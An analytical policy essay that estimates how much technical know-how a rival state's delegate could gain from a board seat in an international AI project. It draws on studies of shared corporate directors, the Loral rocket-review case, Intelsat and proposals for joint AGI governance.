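The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the usual duties of a company's board, including strategic oversight, planning, approving budgets, raising funds, legal compliance and decisions on major changes. Directors don't need to know how to set a learning rate to carry out these duties, but they can't sensibly approve a budget without knowing what the money is for, and in an AI project the reasons for the spending are often technical.

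Suppose the staff of a joint project ask its board for another $300 million and eight weeks. They explain that they stopped a training run because a new way of dividing the model among the chips kept failing, and they want to go back to the old way. They also want to spend less on buying text and more on building reinforcement learning environments, because small tests of these went better than expected. The slides contain no code or settings, and staff collect them after the meeting.

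In ten minutes the delegate has learned that the new method failed at this scale, that the staff still trust the old one, that environments look like a better investment than more text, and that the next model will be about two months late. Most of these are pointers, which the delegate can repeat to an engineer at home without understanding them.

The delegate has not learned how the engineers noticed the failures, what they tried before giving up, or how to build a good environment. A summary for board members would contain far less than Marin published about its troubled run. Marin gave step numbers, settings and failed repairs, and readers still can't learn from them how to recognise a serious loss spike in time.

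A delegate would learn more from attending regularly than from any single meeting. If the board doubles the money for one approach three years in a row, the approach is probably working, even if the staff describe it vaguely. If the staff stop mentioning a method they once praised, it has probably failed. Companies seldom publish their failures, so these could be among the most useful things a delegate learns.

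Board deliberation is also harder for the host to control than a briefing. Staff can prepare a briefing and leave out anything sensitive. But if two senior engineers disagree in front of the board about whether to continue a run, each has to give reasons, and other members may press them for details the delegate would not have thought to ask about.

A board seat therefore seems likely to pass on pointers but very little practical skill. The seat would still matter if the pointers were valuable enough. This conclusion could be wrong if directors learn more from years of meetings than this example suggests.

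### How much work a pointer can save

A simple model gives a rough idea of the value of a pointer. Suppose a team has eight possible ways to fix a problem. Only one works, and the team has no idea which. Each test uses 2 per cent of the compute needed for a full training run. If the team tests the options one at a time in random order, the right one is equally likely to come up at any point from first to eighth, so the average number of tests is:

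(1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5

The search takes 9 per cent of a run on average. In general, if each of *n* options takes *c* to test, the search takes *c*(*n* + 1)/2 on average.

If a delegate tells the team which option works, the team runs one test to confirm it. That uses 2 per cent of a full run instead of the expected 9, a saving of 7 per cent. If a full run occupies all the project's chips for 90 days, the team saves a little over six days. If the delegate reports only that one option failed, seven remain, and the team needs four tests on average and saves just 1 per cent. But reports of failure add up, and a team that hears about four failed options can expect to use 5 per cent of a run on tests.

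The delegate may also be wrong. Suppose the team tests the recommended option first and, if it fails, searches the other seven. If the recommendation is right with probability *p*, the expected cost as a percentage of a run is:

2 + 8(1 − *p*)

A recommendation that is right half the time reduces the cost to 6 per cent. One that is certain to be wrong raises it to 10 per cent, only slightly more than if the team had received no recommendation.

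A false report of failure can do much more harm. If the delegate says that the right option failed, the team will test the other seven without success before going back to it. This takes 16 per cent of a run. It can happen even if the host is honest, because its engineers might have given up on a good method when the real problem was a bug in their code.

| What the team hears | Average number of tests | Cost as a share of a full run |
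|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 9% |
| Which option works | 1 | 2% |
| One option that fails | 4 | 8% |
| Four options that fail | 2.5 | 5% |
| A recommendation that is right half the time | 3 | 6% |
| A wrong recommendation | 5 | 10% |
| A false report that the right option fails | 8 | 16% |

These figures depend on assumptions that often won't hold. Experienced engineers usually have some idea which option is best, and if they would have tried the right one first, the pointer saves them nothing. A team with spare chips can also test all eight options at once. This uses 16 per cent of a run's compute but takes no longer than testing one option, so a pointer would save the team compute but almost no time.

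The model's estimate of a pointer's value can also be too low. If the right option isn't on the team's list, hearing about it could save months of fruitless testing. Some faults appear only at full scale, as Moonshot found with the Muon optimizer, and a warning about one could save a large part of a training run. Hugging Face had to restart training because of a bug, which wasted the equivalent of about 9 per cent of its final run.

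Finally, the model assumes that the team can carry out the test and use the result. Advice to spend more on environments is good only for people who can build good ones. A method that works for the host may also fail on the listener's chips or with its data. A state that has stopped training large models saves nothing until it starts again, and by then the pointer may be out of date.

### Do companies learn from the directors they share?

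Many company directors sit on more than one board, so researchers can check whether companies become more alike when they share a director. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025), nearly 85 per cent of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, had a director in common with another company in the index in the early 2010s. But comparing companies that share directors with companies that don't isn't enough to show that sharing has an effect, because an ambitious company may both recruit well-connected directors and spend more on research.

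#### A change in India's rules

*Do Board Interlocks Increase Innovation?* (Helmers, Patnam and Rau, 2017) uses a reform in India to get round this problem. Between 2001 and 2003, India began to require that non-executives, who don't manage the company, make up at least half the board of most listed companies. Companies that fell short often recruited people who already sat on the boards of companies that complied. The compliant companies therefore gained links to other boards without appointing anyone themselves.

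Helmers and colleagues found that each extra link raised a company's spending on research and development (R&D) by about 9 million rupees, or $200,000. That was nearly seven times the estimate from a simple comparison that ignored why companies had become linked. Most of the clear increase was in running costs, such as scientists' salaries, rather than in equipment.

The companies also filed more patents in Europe and the United States, but this doesn't show that they had learned new technology, because they were mostly seeking foreign protection for inventions they had already patented in India. A director could prompt such filings by mentioning that another company protects its inventions abroad. This is information about business strategy, and the company needs no new technical skill to act on it.

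The R&D result may have a similar explanation. A company raised its R&D spending by about a fifth as much as the average rose among the companies it was linked to. The response was stronger when the companies patented in similar fields. Helmers and colleagues spoke to board members and concluded that a director is unlikely to suggest a completely new line of research, but may persuade a company to pay more attention to work it already does.

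One reason for caution about the result is that non-executive directors might have improved companies in other ways, such as by supervising managers better. Helmers and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only companies that already met the requirement and had neither hired nor dismissed a director for three years, and they still found an increase. The evidence that companies were following the ones they were linked to was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant under a method that took better account of companies with no R&D spending.

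The study's results suggest that companies already doing research spent more on it, while the others did not start. This fits the idea that a company needs absorptive capacity to use what its directors tell it. However, the study measured spending and patents, so it can't show whether any company learned to do something it couldn't do before.

#### Rivals with directors in common

Because the delegate represents a rival, competing companies are a closer comparison. *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding* (Cabezon and Hoberg, 2026) covers 4,260 listed American companies between 1990 and 2019. It counts two companies as direct competitors if the product descriptions in their annual reports were among the most similar 1 per cent. It found that 18.3 per cent of the companies had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor.

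Cabezon and Hoberg also searched the annual reports for the names of 699 technologies. A company was more likely to mention a technology if its competitors had mentioned it the year before. This pattern was stronger in industries where many competitors shared directors, so fashion alone may not explain it.

Changes in state law provided a better test. American directors normally have a duty not to take their company's business opportunities or pass them on to another company they serve. Delaware began to let companies waive part of this duty in 2000, and eight other states followed. Technologies spread even faster among competitors with many shared directors when more of them came under the new laws. This suggests that directors carried something useful between boards, since lowering the legal risk should otherwise have made no difference.

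As technology spread among competitors that shared many directors, their products became more alike, and their profits and market values fell. They spent more on R&D but did not get more valuable patents. Cabezon and Hoberg think some of the extra money went on catching up with ideas already circulating, which again suggests that a company has to do its own work before it can use a pointer.

They found the same damage when they used a different source of change in the board links between companies. In 2004 an influential firm that advises shareholders on how to vote began to oppose directors who sat on more than six boards, which altered those links for reasons unrelated to the companies' research. Among companies whose products were related but less similar, shared directors were instead associated with more distinctive products, higher profits and more valuable patents.

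This is the best statistical evidence that directors pass on technical information. But a company can name a technology in its annual report without being able to make it. If a director says that two rivals are investing heavily in facial recognition, the company may announce its own project within a year, but its engineers will still have to learn how to build the system.

It is also unclear how much of the information came from board meetings. In a 2023 draft, Cabezon and Hoberg found similar effects on products and profits when directors knew each other through jobs at other organisations, such as charities, universities and clubs. Directors who share a board probably also meet elsewhere. Cabezon and Hoberg could not rule out that some directors used leaked technologies for their own benefit, for example to launch start-ups.

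Their best-known example is just as hard to interpret. In 2008 Steve Jobs accused Eric Schmidt, then an Apple director and Google's chief executive, of helping Google develop phones that resembled the iPhone. However, Google had bought Android, the company behind its phone software, in 2005, a year before Schmidt joined Apple's board. From June 2007, Google's engineers could also buy an iPhone and take it apart. Schmidt may have told them something useful, but the similarity of the phones doesn't prove that he did.

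### Why American law treats a board seat as a risk

American officials can review some foreign investments even if the investor gets no control over the company. FindLaw's *Covered investment* reproduces the rule, which has applied since February 2020 to companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Some trusted foreign investors are exempt. For the rest, any one of three rights is enough to allow a review:

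- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a role in important decisions on sensitive matters, such as how the company develops a critical technology, beyond voting as a shareholder

A foreign investor with one board seat can therefore face a review even if the company promises to show it no technical documents. Under US federal regulations published on eCFR, a foreign investor can sit on an investment fund's advisory board and still qualify for an exemption, but only if the seat gives it no access to such technical information.

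This is evidence that officials fear what directors could learn, but it doesn't show what directors have learned. A review may not lead to a ban, and leaks are only one possible reason for concern, since a foreign director could also persuade a company to sell a sensitive product or move its research abroad. The rule also might not cover the delegate, because a seat that a treaty grants to a state may not be an investment.

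The definition of technical information shows how easily a rule can fail to cover pointers. As reproduced by FindLaw, it covers know-how needed to design, develop, test or make a critical technology, including "processes, techniques, or methods". It excludes financial information about a company's performance.

In one official example, a company developing "Technology Z" agrees to tell a foreign investor when it has finished a demonstration prototype, but not how the prototype works. The notice alone does not count as access to technical information. But if the investor's government had been unsure whether Technology Z was possible, the notice might be the most valuable information it could receive. Other governments similarly learned from the first American atomic explosions that an atomic bomb was possible.

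The exclusion of financial information could cause a similar problem. A company's annual profit reveals little about its technology, but a rival's engineers would learn which approaches to investigate first from a budget that shows how much an AI project spends on each one. It is unclear whether such a budget would count as financial or technical information. The export rules on showing or explaining technology to foreigners leave a similar gap.

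### What investors learned from AI companies

Cloud computing companies that invest in AI developers resemble the delegate's government in some ways. They have a stake in a frontier project and receive information about it, but they also build competing models. The FTC used internal company documents to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

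Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in 2024, while competition authorities were looking at the partnership. But according to the FTC, Microsoft would continue to receive information, and there would be regular meetings for OpenAI's main partners. The investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years.

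Microsoft therefore had several ways to learn about OpenAI, and the observer's seat was probably one of the less important ones for its engineers. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Separate terms covered the models. Microsoft would have had less reason to negotiate for the methods if its observer could have learned them by attending meetings.

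The FTC found that technical knowledge moved between partners through emails, meetings between their teams, agreements to share models and employee exchanges. In one internal document, a cloud company wrote that its partnership would help it learn "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models" more quickly. Another internal document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

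The first document is unusually direct evidence that a large technology company expected to gain know-how it lacked, but it doesn't show that the company gained it. The company expected to learn through a working partnership, which involved much more than hearing reports at a board meeting. Its engineers would be able to put the partner's models into products, see what went wrong and ask the people who had built the models.

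The information that reached the cloud companies' own boards was less technical. The documents the FTC cites include forecasts of a partner's revenue for one board and notes from a board meeting about early access to new hardware. Boards may well have discussed technical matters too, since many passages are hidden in the public version of the report. But these examples are what one would expect a board to receive, and they would be more useful for deciding where to invest than for training a model.

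Some cloud companies also made deals that gave senior jobs to the heads of AI start-ups. In March 2024, while it still had an observer's seat at OpenAI, Microsoft hired the chief executive of another AI company, Inflection, to run its consumer AI business. The FTC describes similar deals by Google and Amazon. A company may hire such people for their ideas or leadership as well as their experience, but Microsoft evidently did not consider its access to OpenAI a sufficient substitute for hiring one.

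The FTC's staff reported what the partnerships made possible and said that the advantages needed more study. They did not claim to have found a case in which a cloud company used its partner's secrets to build a better model. Even if such a case came to light, it would be hard to attribute to a board seat, because each investor had many other sources of information.

### When outside engineers comment on a failure

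Conversation can pass on more when engineers discuss a failure with other engineers. On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed seconds into its first flight, destroying a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. The insurers of later launches wanted outsiders to check the Chinese investigation, so Loral led a review committee that included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker.

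The Chinese investigators thought they had traced the crash to one part of the rocket's guidance system. After meeting them, the reviewers wrote that this explanation might not account for everything in the flight data and that the investigators should examine other parts too. The Chinese later concluded that a different part of the guidance system had failed.

A select committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1999 that the reviewers' comments had helped the Chinese find the fault. It also thought that China might have learned better ways to investigate failures, which the Chinese could apply to missiles. Defense Department officials had earlier judged that the review had harmed national security.

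Loral disagreed, saying that the Chinese had done their own investigation, that the committee had only assessed the findings, and that no sensitive technology had changed hands. But it admitted sending the committee's report to China without first getting the State Department's approval. In 2002 it agreed to a $20 million settlement with the government, without admitting or denying the charges.

Both sides could be partly right. The Chinese engineers had the flight data and understood their own rocket, so they might have found the fault without help. But if they were about to settle on the wrong explanation, a few sentences of doubt could have kept them from losing another rocket, because they had a specific problem and could test other explanations themselves. American yes-or-no answers could help French weapon designers so much for the same reason.

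The episode suggests that a host should worry about what the delegate asks as well as what the staff present. Suppose a training run in the delegate's country keeps slowing down, and the engineers there think the chips are at fault. At a briefing, the delegate asks in general terms how the project deals with such slowdowns. One of the project's engineers replies, "It's usually the program that feeds in the data." The delegate may not understand the answer, but the engineers at home could check it the same day.

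A conversation about a fault would not teach board members or officials to diagnose the next one. The House committee thought the Chinese might have learned something about methods as well as causes, and repeated discussions of failures could teach methods if specialists from both sides take part. A diplomat who relays questions and answers is less likely to notice how an expert narrows down the possible causes.

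### Seats and contracts at Intelsat

Intelsat, which had ordered the satellite that the Chinese rocket destroyed, was an attempt to share control of an advanced technology. Countries set it up in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together. The American company Comsat managed it and at first held a majority of the votes. American companies were also far ahead of everyone else in building satellites.

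Intelsat's other members sat on the committee that decided what to buy, so they could hear why the organisation preferred one satellite to another and what each would cost. Several European governments wanted more than that and pressed for a larger share of the manufacturing work. European companies became subcontractors on later Intelsat satellites, so their engineers had to make parts that met an American company's specifications and found out quickly if the parts failed.

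The Europeans evidently did not think that committee seats would give their industries the skills they wanted. But manufacturing contracts also bring jobs and income, so governments would have wanted them even if their engineers had nothing to learn. European countries were developing their own satellites in the same years, so it is hard to say how much they owed to the subcontracts and harder still to find any effect of the seats.

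## How much would a seat in a joint AI project add to what a rival state can already learn?

Intelsat is also the model for one of the most detailed plans for a joint AI project. Researchers have published several such plans, which differ on whether a voting member should also have access to the technology. The plans cover votes, money and the protection of weights in far more detail than what a delegate may see or hear.

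### What the proposals offer members

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as an alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty.

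Under the draft, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and eight allies would share another 15 per cent. Other members could buy up to 23 per cent between them, and China would be invited to join on these terms. Any country that provided more than 1 per cent of the investment would get a seat on the board. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

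The founding members would encrypt the model weights and divide them among themselves, so a rival could buy a board seat without gaining access to the weights. Private companies would train the models under contract. Forethought warns that involving more countries could make information security harder, but it doesn't specify how much board members would learn about the companies' methods.

*Building CERN for AI*, a European plan by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), would give full members both voting rights and access to models that need tight security. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. A delegate who has a vote but no access to documents fits Forethought's plan better.

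Petropoulos and colleagues want to include partner countries partly in the hope that scientists and engineers will take techniques back to their home institutions. They also want to keep sensitive technology from geopolitical competitors, and would allow the project to expel a member for unauthorised technology transfer. That charge would be hard to prove if an engineer took home only better judgement.

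*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan. Many countries would join a ban on large training runs outside the consortium, but few people would take part in its most advanced research. Staff would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Scientists could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar AI projects after leaving.

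This plan comes closest to addressing tacit knowledge, although it doesn't use the term, because its ban on similar work is useful mainly against know-how that people carry in their heads. But the ban would apply to the consortium's scientists, so a delegate who had heard about their work could still go home and advise a national laboratory.

Other proposals offer access as an incentive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering safe technology to countries that accept rules on AI, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests something similar for countries behind the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) includes technical talent and information about training procedures among the things that leading states could share.

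*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists "seats at the table" and regular updates among the benefits that the United States could probably offer without losing its lead. It suggests treating a seat as a share of power if the seat carries significant influence over decisions. By that test, a seat with excellent technical briefings but no vote would look harmless, although the briefings could help a rival's engineers more than a vote would.

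### What a rival can learn without a seat

A seat adds only what the rival would otherwise have learned later or not at all. Publications are the easiest alternative source. For example, any laboratory could read DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1.

Writing papers also brings researchers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. Co-authors presumably discuss experiments that never reach the paper, so they can also pass on some relational tacit knowledge.

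A rival's engineers can inspect the design of an open-weight model and train it further, but they can't learn from the weights which alternatives the makers tried and dropped.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, gives a rival some of that model's abilities but little of the know-how behind them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 72.6 per cent for a distilled model with 32 billion weights and 28.9 per cent for one with 1.5 billion.

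Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests but less well elsewhere.

Hiring is the best way to acquire tacit knowledge. A recruit who has fixed failing training runs can work on the rival's own model, as Checkhov worked on the Glasgow group's crystal. The recruit will also still be there when the next fault appears. Meta's hiring before Muse Spark may be a recent example.

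Companies can also train a rival's future experts. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues note that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. American export rules can apply to a conversation because officials accept that people carry know-how.

A thief gets an exact copy of withheld knowledge, and stolen weights would work once loaded onto enough chips. But a thief usually can't question the people who produced the material, like Khariton's team with Fuchs's papers.

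A delegate could help a rival state understand files it has stolen. Suppose spies copy a file that contains an unusual setting, and nobody at home knows what it is for. At the next briefing, the delegate can ask in general terms about the problem the setting seems to address. A seat might therefore be more useful to a state that also steals files than to one that relies on the seat alone. Staff might notice that the delegate's questions were oddly well informed, but would struggle to prove why.

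| Source | What it mainly gives | What it usually lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Methods and results | Most failures, and judgement about when a method applies | DeepSeek's account of R1, 2025 |
| Open-weight models | A working model and its design | Reasons for the design | The Qwen2.5 models used to distil R1 |
| Distillation | Some of another model's abilities | How to train the original | Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies |
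| Hiring | Judgement, habits and pointers | Files, if the recruit obeys the law | Meta's recruitment before Muse Spark, 2026 |
| Theft | Exact code, weights and records | Someone to answer questions | Fuchs's papers on the American bomb, 1945 |
| A board seat | Pointers and early news of decisions | Practice, and the details needed to carry out the work | Microsoft's observer at OpenAI, until 2024 |

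A seat has two advantages over most of these sources. It can provide news of failures before anyone publishes them, and it lets the rival ask questions. Recruits offer both too, but they stop getting news of their old employer when they leave, while a delegate continues to get news of the project.

### When the other sources dry up

A seat may add little for a rival that has other good ways to learn the same things. Suppose the project makes 20 findings a year that would help the rival's engineers, and the delegate hears about 8 of them. If 15 of the 20 would reach the rival within a few months anyway, and the delegate's 8 are a random selection, then on average the seat adds 2 findings and a head start on 6 others.

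A joint project could change this by replacing the companies that the other findings would have leaked from. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a project led by the United States and its allies could absorb private developers, leaving perhaps one frontier project instead of perhaps four. With fewer companies publishing papers, releasing weights and competing for staff, perhaps only 5 of the 20 findings would reach the rival if it had no seat. Of the delegate's 8 findings, 6 would then be completely new to the rival.

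The same meetings would give the rival three times as many new findings, even though the host told the delegate nothing extra. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the seat by how much a rival can learn today, when several companies compete and some of them publish. The delegate probably wouldn't hear a random selection of findings, though. Boards hear mostly about large decisions, which may be the most likely to leak by other routes, and that would make the seat worth less.

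Distillation might even become easier. Forethought proposes cheap but restricted access to the project's models for countries that stop frontier training. If a million people in such a country each received 1,000 tokens of answers a day, they would collect 4 billion tokens in four days. Answers to everyday questions make poorer training data than answers to carefully chosen ones, and the project could watch for suspicious use. Still, more could leak through this access than through delegates, and a host that worried only about delegates could overlook it.

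### Two countries with the same seat

Suppose the staff tell the board that a new optimizer worked well on small models but made the largest model unstable, so they are going back to the old optimizer. Delegates from two countries hear this and report it accurately.

One of the countries has an experienced laboratory with 50,000 chips, and its engineers were about to use the same optimizer in a large run. They check the warning, a single sentence from a board meeting, keep the old optimizer and avoid losing three weeks. This saves them 50,000 × 24 × 21, or about 25 million, chip-hours, worth about $50 million at $2 an hour.

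The other country has no such laboratory and few chips. Nobody there is training a model large enough to have the problem, so the warning saves nothing. The country would get more from downloading an open-weight model or sending students to a good laboratory abroad. Its government still learns that the next model may be late, which could help it plan.

A seat-holding country with a weak AI industry could also pass the warning to an ally that has a laboratory. A host that gives seats only to such countries must therefore consider whom they might tell.

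The warning's benefit does not necessarily keep rising with the number of chips a laboratory has. A laboratory with many spare chips can test several optimizers at once and may find the fault itself. An equally skilled laboratory with a tenth of the chips can run fewer full-scale tests, so the warning could matter more to its progress, even if it saves less money.

#### How much training the agreement allows

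The laboratory can use the warning only if the agreement still lets it train large models. Forethought would require permission for training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. By Epoch's rough estimate, xAI used about half that for Grok 4, so a member could use about twice as many calculations as xAI did without asking. Hausenloy and colleagues, writing when models were smaller, suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1.

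In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects models to keep improving under a limit on compute because researchers would find better data and algorithms. A laboratory that couldn't legally use more chips would have to rely on such improvements, so a hint about a more efficient method could be worth more to it than before the limit.

### If a state has disbanded its frontier teams

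A lower limit, or a promise to stop all frontier work, could lead a state to disband its teams. If it later left the agreement, it would have to rebuild them. What its delegate had learned might help, but its engineers would be out of practice.

Finke suggests that a state leaving in extraordinary circumstances should give four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement building a data centre that would let it catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when building began could resume training in time to stay ahead.

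This assumes they still have people who can manage a large run. A state that kept its data centres but needed a year to assemble a team would not be ready when the notice period ended. It might give notice and then hire, or quietly start hiring first, and other members could find that early hiring hard to distinguish from hiring for ordinary research.

A rough calculation can show how the departure of engineers offsets what the state gains from the delegate's pointers. Suppose the delegate brings home ten useful pointers a year, and half of the older ones go out of date each year. Suppose also that the share of pointers the state can use equals the share of its experienced engineers who remain.

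| Years after the team disbands | Pointers still current | Usable if 30% of the engineers leave each year | Usable if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 3.3 | 11.4 |

With these invented figures, the seat is most useful after two or three years. After five, the state that loses engineers slowly gets about three and a half times as much from the same meetings as the one that loses them faster. A host that wants to slow a restart should therefore watch what the member's engineers are doing at least as closely as what its delegate hears.

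The calculation may overstate the decline, because one excellent engineer alone could understand most of the pointers, and AI agents might do some of the departed engineers' work. It may also understate the decline, because a team that has never worked on the newest chips could fail to use any of the pointers, even if half its members had stayed.

A host might accept, as part of the bargain, that a member could restart its own AI programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. A member that could not restart would depend entirely on its partners' promises and might refuse to join. On this view, letting the delegate keep up with the field helps protect the member if its partners break the agreement, but the same knowledge would also help a state that planned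 to break the agreement itself.

### Why the host would rather say less

A host can't make a delegate forget a conversation the way it can change a stolen password. It also can't easily trace a leak, because a rival that drops a bad method after a briefing looks just like one that discovered the problem on its own.

Staff also can't be sure which remarks are dangerous, because they don't know what the rival's engineers are stuck on. "We went back to the old optimizer" sounds like routine news, but it would help engineers in the delegate's country who are about to make the same mistake. Since each government wants its own delegate, a project with 20 members has at least 20 people who might pass on such remarks.

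A commenter on the forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, to stop technology from spreading beyond a project with several member states. The commenter added that this alone could make such a project undesirable, and noted that Forethought had left the question for future work.

The objection is strongest for weights and code, which a recipient can use immediately. It is weaker for a delegate without documents, who mostly passes on hints about what to try. But a project with many members would also have staff from several countries and data centres in some of those countries, so limiting what delegates hear would not remove the main risk.

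### Why the member needs to understand what it hears

The member can reply that its vote is worthless if the delegate it sends doesn't understand the question. Under Forethought's plan, the board would decide which company to hire, what principles to build into the models and when to deploy them. A delegate who can't judge the technical advice has to trust the staff or copy another member's vote.

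A small shareholder has an even stronger reason to want information. The United States could outvote everyone else on ordinary matters, so other members would have to rely on persuasion, publicity or the threat of leaving. They would struggle to use any of these well without knowing what the project was doing.

The two arguments conflict over safety tests. Suppose the staff report that a new model completed only 5 of 100 dangerous tasks. This is reassuring if the testers tried everything they could to make it succeed. But with better instructions and tools, the model might have completed 40. A responsible delegate would ask how hard the testers had tried, and a full answer would include techniques for improving a model's performance, which the rival could use on its own models.

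### Which technical discussions give the most away

Bucknall and colleagues assessed how safely rivals could cooperate on four areas of AI safety. They asked whether cooperation might advance AI generally, help one rival more than another, expose other sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area | What a rival might gain | Assessment |
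|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system | Details of hardware and security, or properties of a model that its developer hadn't known | Less difficult |
| Protocols: agreeing on shared procedures | Little, if they set down what everyone already knows | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure: sharing software or chips | Tools or computing power that could also improve AI models | More difficult |
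| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Techniques for getting better performance, and tests by which to measure progress | More difficult |

One example of a technique from evaluations is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. A delegate could repeat those four words at home without understanding why they work. Most techniques are more complicated, but even a short remark can reveal a valuable one.

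Bucknall and colleagues think verification is safer partly because partners can limit it to claims they have already made to one another. If the project has declared that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, an inspector can confirm this without learning how the engineers kept the loss stable. But an inspector inside a data centre could also note what hardware it contains and where its security is weak, so what a rival learns depends as much on how a claim is checked as on the claim itself.

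The assessment rests on expert judgement, not on records of what rivals have learned from one another. It also stresses that more difficult areas can still be worth cooperating on. Testing for false or biased answers, for example, need not reveal anything about cyberattacks or weapons.

States can sometimes share a safety method without sharing the technology it protects. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Methods for making AI models safer may be harder to share in this way, because some of them also make the models more useful.

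The project could ask independent experts to judge the tests and tell the board only whether the tests were adequate. Petropoulos and colleagues propose an outside board that would audit safety and security and advise the member states. Outside review would keep most techniques from delegates, much as embedded evaluators now read records that companies withhold from the public.

But the member would have to trust experts whose reasoning it couldn't check. If it insisted on nominating one of them, that expert would see far more than the delegate and would be more likely to understand it. The host could require the nominee to work elsewhere for a few years afterwards, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for scientists, but it would need the rival government's help to enforce the rule.
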